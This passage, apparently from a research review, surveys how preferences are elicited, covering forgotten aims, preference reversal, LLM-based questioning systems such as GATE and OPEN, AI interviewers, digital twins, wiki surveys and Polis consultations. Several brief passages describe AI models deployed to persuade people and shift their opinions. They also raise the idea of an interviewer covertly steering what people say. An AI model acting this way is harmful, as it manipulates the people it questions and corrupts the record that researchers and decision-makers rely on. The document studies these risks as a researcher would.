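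Giving examples was less successful in another experiment, with 158 students. Some of them saw four sample aims, such as a school's reputation, before they started. Allowing for those four, they did not list significantly more aims than students who saw no examples. They also missed more of the aims that they later ticked, 10.8 compared with 7.9. The examples seem to have kept their attention on similar ideas. Pollsters who add "such as jobs or health care" to an open question may be making other answers less likely.

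Students who saw headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" at the start wrote 12.7 aims instead of 9.2, but missed just as many of the aims on the researchers' list. In a study of 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, those who had already made a list added 4.5 aims when they saw headings, though the second attempt may have helped them more than the headings did.

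People overlook possible actions as well as aims. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney found that people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of the alternatives they could have considered. The alternatives they missed were, on average, as good as the ones they identified. Using their aims as prompts helped people think of more and better alternatives. For instance, a job-seeker who remembers wanting to live near family might think of employers in their home town.

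This makes it useful to ask about aims before options. Someone who can't name a policy or product that doesn't exist yet may still be able to describe what it should achieve. Other people can then propose ways to achieve it, as they do in surveys that let respondents add answers for others to consider.

### Whether the checklist creates the aims

All of these studies count an aim as missed if someone ticks it on a list. But ticking a box is easy, and people like to appear thorough. Pew notes that some survey respondents, especially those with less education, tend to agree with whatever statement they see. If the business students did the same, the researchers overestimated how much the students had forgotten.

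In Study 3, Bond and colleagues included a bogus aim, mentoring other employees, among the items students rated, and it received an average rating of only 2.9 out of 9. This shows that the students read the items before rating them, but not that they ticked boxes on the checklist carefully, because the bogus aim appeared only at the rating stage.

Students ticked only about half of the items on each list, so they weren't agreeing with everything. Most of them also ranked at least one missed aim among their top five. Unlike ticking an extra box, putting an aim in the top five means leaving out another, so a general habit of agreeing can't easily explain these rankings. In Study 3, missed aims averaged 6.8 out of 9, well above the 4.7 for improving communication skills, a reasonable aim that only five students had ticked.

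The matching stage probably made people's own lists seem more complete than they were. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. A stricter comparison would have found more missed aims. People may still have ticked too many aims, but the excess would have to be very large to account for half of all the aims.

A better test would include several plausible but unimportant aims on the checklist itself. Researchers could also check whether the aims people recognise on the list affect what they do. Bond and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that forgetting aims leads to worse decisions. If students who saw the full list chose different internships from those who didn't, and were happier with them a year later, it would be hard to argue that they had ticked the extra aims only out of politeness.

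A checklist also can't rule out the possibility that it gives students new aims instead of reminding them of ones they already had. A student may tick "allows me to meet interesting people" and sincerely rate it 7, but only because reading it made the idea attractive.

### Preferences formed by being asked

Many psychologists think that people don't keep a complete set of preferences in memory and often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

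The best-known evidence is *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- A 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students asked more for the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

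The usual explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the $16 prize and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that careless experiments had produced it, but the pattern persisted even when they paid people according to their decisions.

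This is a more serious problem than the difference between open and closed questions. When someone omits an aim and later recognises it on a list, the two answers are compatible, and the second is more complete. But if someone ranks two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them, they may not have a single ranking for either method to find.

Experiments on *choice blindness* also raise doubts about the reasons people give for their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face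 had.

The researchers later tried a similar trick with a survey on moral issues. People marked their opinions on paper, and a hidden mechanism reversed the meaning of two statements before they discussed their answers. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

These results are a reason to be cautious about written explanations, including the reasons people give for preferring one AI answer to another. But they don't show that the original choices were meaningless. Someone can slightly prefer one face to another and soon forget which it was. With the moral statements, some people may also have trusted the paper more than their memory. And choices between strangers' faces are a poor guide to decisions people care about, since nearly all parents would notice if someone swapped the school they had chosen for their child.

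The main reply is that people construct some preferences and have others already. Plott argued that people whose choices are inconsistent at first often become more consistent with practice and feedback. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson went further in 2008, suggesting that people can have a lasting disposition to like something before they encounter it, so that experience reveals the preference rather than creating it. The minivan may be an example. Millions of families bought one within a few years, which would be surprising if their needs had depended on how a salesperson phrased a question.

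Some apparent instability is also measurement error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, examined surveys that asked the same Americans about political issues more than once. Answers to single questions changed a lot over time. When the researchers averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, people's views were much more stable, because random errors in individual answers partly cancelled out.

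Averaging works for subjects such as government spending, where pollsters can ask dozens of related questions and people have had years to form a view. It is harder to use for a new option that nobody has discussed. A researcher could describe the option in several ways, ask about it in different formats, and ask again a few weeks later. If people like it each time, they probably have a real preference for it, though the first interview may have helped form that preference. If their answers depend on the description, they haven't made up their minds.

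## Trials of AI systems that question individuals

People leave out aims that matter to them, and follow-up questions can bring some of these back. Skilled interviewers routinely ask such questions, but they are expensive. Language models can ask them cheaply, and researchers have been testing how well they do it since 2023. Some of these systems are designed to predict one person's choices, while others collect interviews from hundreds or thousands of people for researchers to analyse.

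Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. The name covers any method in which a model writes its own questions, adapts them to earlier answers and lets people reply in their own words. A good method keeps this sum low, on average across users:

α × effort + β × error

Effort is what the person puts into answering the questions, such as time or words typed. Error is how far the model's predictions are from the person's own judgments. The weights α and β set how much each matters. Someone choosing what to read at breakfast might accept rough predictions to avoid ten minutes of questions, whereas a hospital deciding how to rank patients on a waiting list should accept far more questions to get better predictions.

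The researchers used GPT-4 as the questioner and tried three kinds of question:

- *Examples to judge.* The model makes up an item, such as an article about yoga and mental health, and asks whether the person would read it.
- *Yes-or-no questions.* The model asks, for instance, whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- *Open questions.* The model asks which online forums the person uses and what draws them there.

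Participants could explain their answers whatever kind of question they were asked. When the model asked one participant whether they liked articles about politics, the participant said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes enjoyed reading about it.

### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two more groups rated news stories from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers used GPT-4 to predict those judgments from each person's earlier answers, paragraph or ratings.

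The score is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much and how quickly this score rose from its level before GPT-4 knew anything about the person. If two interviews both raise the score by 0.1, one within the first minute and the other steadily over all five minutes, the faster one gets nearly twice as much credit on the measure that includes speed.

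Questioning people improved the predictions on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a statistically significant gain. GPT-4's questions did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of the final score, and in seven of ten when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on every subject, but with only 20 to 30 people in each group, the researchers couldn't confirm this for the bread question. For articles, open questions did best, and clearly better than having people rate existing articles.

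Participants generally found GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions seemed especially easy.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but some people had written rules that they didn't follow. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had probably forgotten about universities until they saw an example, much as business students forgot aims that they recognised on a list.

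The test counts the judgment as correct and the rule as a mistake. That seems right for the .edu address, but it could be wrong for the stolen bread. Someone might believe that stealing is never acceptable, make an exception for a sympathetic case, and regret it on reflection. The test would still score a method that learned the exception above one that learned the rule.

### Keeping a record of uncertainty

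In the GATE trials, GPT-4 chose its questions without an explicit record of what it had learned or how certain that information was. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called OPEN that keeps such a record.

GPT-4 starts by listing ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program keeps a large set of guesses about how much weight the person gives each feature. It goes through all 990 possible comparisons between two options with two features each and picks the one whose answer should narrow down the guesses most. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question with two sample articles. After the person chooses, the program favours the guesses that fit the choice.

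Suppose the program thinks a reader is equally likely to be a science fan, who would pick a science article over a political one 80% of the time, or a politics fan, who would do so 20% of the time. If the reader picks science, the chance that they are a science fan rises from 50% to 80%. Asking about travel and food would leave that chance at 50% if both kinds of reader would answer the same way, so the program asks about science and politics.

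Handa and colleagues tested several combinations of questioning and prediction methods, with about 40 people for each. After five minutes of questions, participants chose between 15 pairs of real articles from the *New York Times*. OPEN predicted these choices best. The program's predictions were more accurate when it had chosen the comparisons itself than when GPT-4 had chosen them unaided. The program also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did when both used people's answers to OPEN's comparisons.

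But when GPT-4 made the predictions from both kinds of answer, open questions were far more informative than comparisons. OPEN led overall because the program made better use of the answers, and the program could only read choices between pairs. Handa and colleagues suggest the obvious next step, letting it learn from open answers too, but did not test it.

Like a conjoint study, OPEN misses any feature that isn't on its list. If humour isn't among the ten features GPT-4 listed, a reader who mainly wants funny articles could say so only in answer to an open question.

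Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned. People may know that they like science more than sport without knowing whether they would prefer a sports story about their home town to a dull science story.

### Knowing when to ask

GATE and OPEN are early results with a model that companies have long since replaced. Researchers have since studied whether a model can tell when it needs to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing an apartment, with one preference still unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should pick it. If the missing preference would change the choice, the model should ask about it. If no apartment fits the budget and the commute, more questions about preferences won't help,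 and the model should suggest changing one of the limits.

The researchers built 4,320 problems of this kind and computed the right response to each. GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response 93% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it already had enough information to act. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on such problems. The instructions caused part of the difficulty. In a separate set of paired problems, one problem in each pair needed a question or a change and the other did not. GPT-6-Astra got both right in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the researchers spelled out what each type of response had to contain.

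AI interviewers can also ask real people too many questions. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues were preparing interviews about migration in Germany when OpenAI released GPT-5 (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2026). Given the instructions they had written for GPT-4o, the new model lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o.

Models can also fail to detect that they lack information. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested models on selection problems with no valid option and on questions that a person's stated preferences didn't settle. For example, the researchers told a model how someone ranked single items, then asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even if it was the only item in that bundle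 and the other bundle had twenty. Somebody who likes mangoes best might still prefer twenty other pieces of fruit to one mango. The models seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks. But on one of them, it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when there was enough information.

These are logic problems with no human participants, so they can't show how often an unnecessary question or a silent assumption would bother anyone. A silent assumption is the more serious error because an unnecessary question wastes only a few seconds, while an assumption can lead to a choice the person would have rejected, and they may never find out why.

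### Interviews by people and by AI

Social scientists have a different use for AI questioners: conducting interviews that they can read and compare, at a scale that human interviewers can't manage. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer, who asked them about a time when they had needed help with their studies. All the interviews used the same chat window and the same list of main questions, and the students knew whether their interviewer was human or AI. The AI ran on a very small model that the researchers could host themselves.

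| Average per interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Length of each answer | 150 characters | 112 characters |
| Total text from the student | 1,968 characters | 3,244 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| How relevant they were (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI got more text mainly because it was fast. It took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers needed about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. The students spent about half an hour in the chat with either kind of interviewer.

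The difference in specificity could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the AI and human interviewers were equally good. Its results are consistent with human interviewers being better by as much as 0.7 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Five students also skipped a total of 22 questions, all with the AI. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether these students found it easier to refuse a machine or were tired of its follow-ups, which often continued up to the limit.

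The comparison may also slightly favor the AI. On the first day it repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system. The two human interviewers had training but weren't experts, and having to type probably put them at a disadvantage.

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, had sociology PhD students grade transcripts from human and AI interviewers without telling them which was which. The students graded each transcript from 1 to 5 against what an expert could have achieved in a half-hour text chat.

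| Interview | Average grade |
|---|---|
| AI, by voice | 3.9 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so most of these gaps could be chance. When the graders compared the same transcripts with what an expert could do in person, the face-to-face interviews came first. In an earlier round, two graders who read the same transcript often disagreed (their grades had a correlation of 0.41). These results are reasonable evidence that an AI can run a competent interview, but they don't show that the interviews reveal what people want, because the graders had never met the people interviewed and could judge only how the questioning went.

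### Longer answers and more accurate ones

AI interviews reliably get people to write more. Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what gave their lives meaning and randomly assigned them to answer in an AI interview or a set of text boxes. People in the interviews wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 in the boxes.

The extra words seem to have improved people's opinion of the result only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who were interviewed gave the interview 3.58 for how well it captured their sources of meaning, while people with text boxes gave their writing 3.45. Most people thought 190 words had already covered the subject well.

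Two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of responses, each containing one interview and one set of text-box answers, and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments. But Geiecke and Jaravel had matched the longest interview with the longest written answer, the second longest with the second longest, and so on, so the interview was usually much longer than the answer beside it. In the only judgment that favoured the text boxes, the written answer was the longest in the study. The students may have been rewarding length, or people may have needed the space to say something useful.

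In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) used a web survey of 1,800 Americans to examine what follow-up questions add. The survey covered subjects such as the country's most important issue. For one group, a chatbot could ask one follow-up to each answer, usually asking for more detail. These people gave more specific answers to the questions about political issues and the economy, and explained themselves more often.

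However, their additional words were much like everyone else's, and their vocabulary was no more varied. Barari and colleagues take this as a sign that the follow-ups may not have brought up many new ideas. Counting words is a crude test of this, since "my landlord doubled the rent" could be an important new fact made of common words. The follow-ups doubled the average length of the survey from three minutes to six, and made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to quit after the first question.

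The interviews in Germany are better evidence that conversation can show things a list would miss. Wuttke and colleagues interviewed people about migration, then asked them every question on the subject from a major election study. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal FDP were fairly close on an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, at 5.2 and 6.5. But passages about social cohesion made up 19% of what Social Democrat supporters said about the issue, and only 9% of what FDP supporters said.

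Nobody in this study answered the same questions in a plain text box, so a single open question might have revealed the same difference. The final analysis also covers only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview. The researchers couldn't match the interview to the survey for about a quarter, and many others dropped out, especially when they had to use voice. Those who finished said the interview captured their views better than the standard questions did, but many would still choose the standard survey next time, particularly those who had typed their answers.

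To find out whether interviews are accurate, researchers need something to check them against. Geiecke and Jaravel describe one such test by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, who used AI interviews to ask why many people don't invest in the stock market. People's answers predicted their choices in another survey months later, so they weren't just making up reasons to please the interviewer. The GATE trials also had an independent check, and more text didn't always mean better predictions. Yes-or-no questions, which need hardly any typing, led to better predictions than written paragraphs on every subject.

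### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its AI model, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions, including what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and added its own follow-ups.

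Claude then put each person in one category according to what they wished for. The most common category was doing better work, at 19%, followed by personal transformation, help with managing daily life, and free time. Many people started by talking about productivity, then gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family.

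A text box with no follow-up would probably have missed this. But follow-up questions also make the ranking depend on how far the interviewer pushed. Someone who wants to automate email so they can leave work early and see their children could be classified under work, daily life or free time, and Claude had to pick one.

The percentages also depend on what Claude was looking for. When it classified people's answers to a question about their worries, 27% mentioned that AI is unreliable. When it searched the whole interview for harms, the figure was 37%.

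With so many people, the random error on the 19% is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but this matters less because they were not a random sample. They were active users of Claude who chose to spend time talking to it, and Anthropic acknowledges that such people had already found AI valuable enough to keep using. The interviewer also asked for a positive vision before asking about worries. The results are a good source of things that people want from AI, including some that a survey designer might not have thought of, but a poor guide to how common each wish is among people in general.

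When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes. This supports the claim that these users had benefited from AI, at least in their own opinion. It doesn't show whether the interview captured what they wanted or whether Claude put them in the right category, since a person can be very happy with Claude even if it misclassified their main wish.

Some people may also have held back criticism of Claude because Claude was interviewing them, though 12% did worry that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too agreeable. Claude also sorted the answers and helped pick the quotations, so if it tends to misunderstand certain wishes, it could make the same mistake at every stage. A simple check would be to have people, or another company's model, classify a random sample of the interviews.

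### Predicting a person's answers from an interview

A *proxy prediction* is a model's prediction of how a particular person would rate an option they haven't seen. Fish and colleagues relied on such predictions to choose their abortion statements. If proxy predictions were accurate enough, researchers could interview someone once and then use the model to predict how that person would rate thousands of new options.

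In the best-known test, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, mostly about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later.

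The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the first figure to the second, which is 85%. Using this ratio is fair in principle, because a model can hardly be expected to match people's answers more often than they match their own, but 85% is easy to misread as the share of answers the model got right.

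Park and colleagues also tested the model without the interview, giving it only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views. It scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points.

To find out what a particular person wants, a model must be able to tell people apart, and a high score doesn't necessarily show that it can. If 75% of people support a policy, a model that predicts that everyone supports it will be right 75% of the time without distinguishing supporters from opponents.

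Later work on *digital twins*, models that imitate particular people, tested this more directly. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies with Americans who had already answered hundreds of questions about themselves, and had each person's twin take part too. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models that knew only people's demographics. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Detailed information improved the correlation, but not enough to make the twins good substitutes for individuals.

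These studies used different information and asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. The General Social Survey asks about familiar subjects, many of which are likely to come up in two hours of conversation. The twins faced a wider range of tasks, including new ones. Unlisted options are more like the new tasks, so the weaker result is more relevant here. Better models may have narrowed the gap since.

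### Whether the questioner steers the answer

In the GATE study, Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. They compared how many people said yes to each test case after answering GPT-4's questions with how many did after writing a paragraph, and found no sign of a shift.

That is evidence against large, consistent effects, but the groups were small. With about 25 people writing paragraphs on each subject and 75 answering questions, chance could produce a gap of 20 points on any one test case. The comparison would also miss changes that cancel out, for example if the questions made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. There was also no reason for GPT-4's questions to favour one answer.

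Other studies have found signs of influence. Geiecke and Jaravel asked people after the interview or the text boxes whether they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning. Of those who talked to the AI, 52% said they could, compared with 41% of those who used the boxes. Since the researchers had assigned people at random, the interview probably caused most of the difference. It may have helped people work out what they already valued, or made them feel committed to what they had just said. In the Bluesky study, by contrast, the interview seems to have made people harder to please.

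Barari and colleagues found clearer evidence that people go along with an AI's interpretation. For one group in their survey, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether the category was right. Human coders later judged a sample of the same answers.

| Question | Chatbot's categories that respondents accepted | Chatbot's categories that human coders accepted |
|---|---|---|
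| Most important issue | 96% | 80% |
| Reason for view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Some of this gap may be the coders' mistakes, since people know what they meant better than a coder does. But the coders put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time. Many people apparently accepted a category that didn't fit. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to discover unlisted options, because asking people to confirm a category works worst when the right one isn't on the list.

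Language models can also change people's opinions when somebody sets them up to. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The conversations shifted opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, more than a written message did.

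An interviewer instructed to stay neutral should have much less effect. But the person being interviewed can't see the instructions, so these experiments still make GATE's null result a weak basis for trusting any AI questioner. A company could tell its interviewer to spend more time on wishes its products already satisfy, without the interviewer expressing an opinion.

Neutral instructions can also exclude useful questions. Geiecke and Jaravel told their interviewer never to suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme". That rules out most of GATE's yes-or-no questions and made-up examples, since asking whether someone likes articles about health suggests health as an answer. Yet people found these questions easiest, and an example can remind someone of a thing they had forgotten, like the .edu address. An interviewer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking open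 questions first, introducing examples only at the end, and recording which wishes people mentioned before they saw any.

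## Field studies: citizens' assemblies and platforms where participants add options

An interview can reveal a wish that nobody had put on a list, but not how many other people share it. In a *wiki survey*, people can add options while the survey is running, and later respondents vote on them. Salganik and Karen Levy developed the method and named it after Wikipedia.

In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used a wiki survey to collect ideas for PlaNYC 2030, the city's sustainability plan. Staff wrote 25 seed ideas, such as requiring big buildings to become more energy-efficient. A website showed each visitor two ideas at random and asked which was better for creating "a greener, greater New York City". Visitors could pick one or say they couldn't decide, and could continue with new pairs for as long as they liked. They could also submit their own ideas at any point, and staff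 added the ideas they approved to the pool for later visitors to judge.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran a similar survey about education that autumn.

| | PlaNYC | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses to pairs | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas that respondents submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Submitted ideas that staff approved | 244 | 231 |
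| Respondents' ideas in the final top ten | 8 | 7 |
| Number expected if authorship made no difference | 9 | 8 |

Respondents wrote most of the top ten ideas in both surveys, but they also wrote most of the ideas in the pool. In New York they wrote 244 of the final 269, so they would have had about nine of the top ten if their ideas had been as good as the staff's. The staff's 25 seed ideas did slightly better than this would predict, and their average score was higher too. But respondents added nearly ten times as many ideas, some very unpopular and some very popular.

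The top idea in New York was to ban fracking, a method of extracting gas, in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. Staff said they would have written "protect the watershed" instead, so the idea was partly a new way to express something the office already wanted. Another popular idea was to connect ships in port to the electricity grid so they don't have to run their engines. Staff hadn't listed this in any form, perhaps because it involved both energy and freight, which different teams handled.

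### Scoring ideas that few people have compared

The 269 ideas form 36,046 possible pairs, more than the total number of responses. The average New York respondent judged only 22 pairs. But the average idea appeared about 240 times, which is enough to estimate its general popularity.

An idea's score is the estimated chance that a random respondent would prefer it to another random idea from the pool. The website used a quick formula:

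score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

An idea that nobody has judged scores 50. An idea with three wins and one loss scores 67, and one with 300 wins and 100 losses scores 75, because the 1 added to wins and the 2 added to total votes matter less as votes accumulate.

This formula has two weaknesses. Someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who votes once, and beating a popular idea counts no more than beating an unpopular one. For their published results, Salganik and Levy used a model that estimates how much each respondent values each idea. If a respondent never saw an idea, the estimate is based on how other people judged it. The model doesn't use the respondent's votes on similar ideas, so a keen cyclist who never saw a bike lane proposal gets the same estimate for it as anyone else who never saw it. The formula and the model gave very similar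 scores, with a correlation of about 0.95.

Ideas that arrive late have less time to collect votes. The website partly corrects for this by showing each pair with a probability proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on it so far, so a pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. Even so, an idea from the final week may get few votes, and only from people who came in that week. If votes were independent, a score near 50 would have a margin of error of about ±6 points with 240 votes and ±22 points with 20. Some of the wide variation in scores among respondents' ideas may therefore be noise.

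The scores are also only relative, so a high score doesn't prove that people liked the idea. Neither survey used a random sample, so the results describe only the people who took part. Salganik and Levy suggest checking whether people judge the same pair the same way twice and whether scores predict later behaviour, but they had not yet done either check.

Language models have made it possible to add people's ideas to an ordinary survey within seconds. Velez (2024), in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, asked 820 Americans which issues mattered to them. GPT-4 turned each answer into a short label and dropped duplicates. Each person then rated their own issue and eight others for personal importance. The pool of issues began with eight from Gallup's polls, and the software showed highly rated issues more often. People gave some of their highest ratings to the cost of living and healthcare costs.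 They also gave high ratings to privacy protections and access to mental health care, which most lists of national issues would leave out.

This way of picking questions finds popular issues quickly, but an issue that gets a few low ratings early on seldom appears again. To limit this problem, Velez gave every issue a small minimum chance of being shown. Salganik and Levy's rule instead collects extra votes on the options that have had the fewest, which makes it better for learning about the whole list.

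### Polis and the search for agreement between groups

*Polis* is an online platform that shows people one short statement at a time. They agree, disagree or pass, and can submit their own statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who helped develop the software, describe how it analyses the votes:

1. It records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
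2. It finds the two dimensions on which people differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a map.
3. It sorts people who are close together on the map into two to five opinion groups.
4. It multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement to find the statements that every group tends to support.

Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. In the larger group, 90% agree with statement A, but only 20% do in the smaller. In both groups, 65% agree with statement B. A has more support overall, 76% to 65%, but Polis ranks B first as a point of agreement because it multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which gives 0.42 for B and 0.18 for A. This stops a large group from putting a statement first through its size alone.

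Polis had its first large test in national policy in 2015, when Taiwan's government was deciding how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements, leaving 98. Participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance.

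The results depended heavily on which statements participants wrote. Opponents of Uber disagreed that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could be better, and nearly everyone agreed with a statement that Uber's arrival was a chance to improve them. If nobody had written that statement, the votes would have shown only a disagreement about taxi drivers.

### A 25-year plan for Bowling Green

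Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, expects to grow from about 150,000 residents to 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025, the county used Polis to ask people what they wanted the area to become. According to the project's report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. That is about one participant for every 19 residents, far more than attend a typical public meeting.

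The average participant voted 131 times and so saw only about 3% of the roughly 4,000 ideas. Organisers also removed many submissions. About a week before the end, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that nearly 3,500 of about 5,500 submitted statements remained after moderation, which was mainly to remove repetition.

Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* that on more than half the ideas, at least 80% of voters agreed. The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, took this as a sign that people are less divided than they seem. He may be right, but people can easily agree with a better riverfront, more parks and less traffic when they don't have to choose between them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at ranking priorities and that a wiki survey, which makes people choose, is better.

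About 100 local volunteers, working in eight groups, combined the public's ideas with their own. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the organisers presented to the county government that April, lists nine priority initiatives. One includes developing the riverfront, which had received over 80% positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* The county has also approached the federal government for riverfront funding, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. So the results reached decision-makers, but it's harder to tell how much difference they made, because the volunteers had been planning for the area's growth since before the consultation and might have picked the riverfront anyway.

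We also can't tell whether the participants resembled the county's population, because the organisers stored no demographic data. People who are busy, dislike websites or have given up on local politics may have stayed away. As with Anthropic's interviews, having many participants doesn't correct for this.

### What happens in a typical Polis conversation

The best evidence on how people use Polis comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which analysed 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten people came back. Only about 16% of participants wrote a statement.

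The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations where organisers approved few new ones, but on only 15% in more open conversations. People with fewer statements to judge also cast slightly more votes (33 compared with 27), perhaps because they could see they were nearing the end. So when people can add more options, each person judges a smaller share of them.

The software fills in the statements people skip with averages, which makes those who voted on few statements look more moderate on the map than they are. To correct for this, it moves them away from the centre. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from it (√(100/25) = 2). Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". It can push people too far out, because the software tends to show the most revealing statements first.

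Polis also has a bias against statements that start badly. Under its usual rules, if ten people have voted on each of two statements, one that all ten supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that all ten opposed, provided the two divide the groups equally. This saves people's time, but a proposal with a small, enthusiastic following may disappear before its supporters see it. (A bug made the selection random between March 2025 and July 2026.)

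The opinion groups also call for some caution. Polis always reports at least two, so it can't show that everyone belongs to a single group. It reported exactly two in three quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 cases. The software builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that a recent consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public participation project, produced five groups. Five is the most that Polis can report, so there may have been more.

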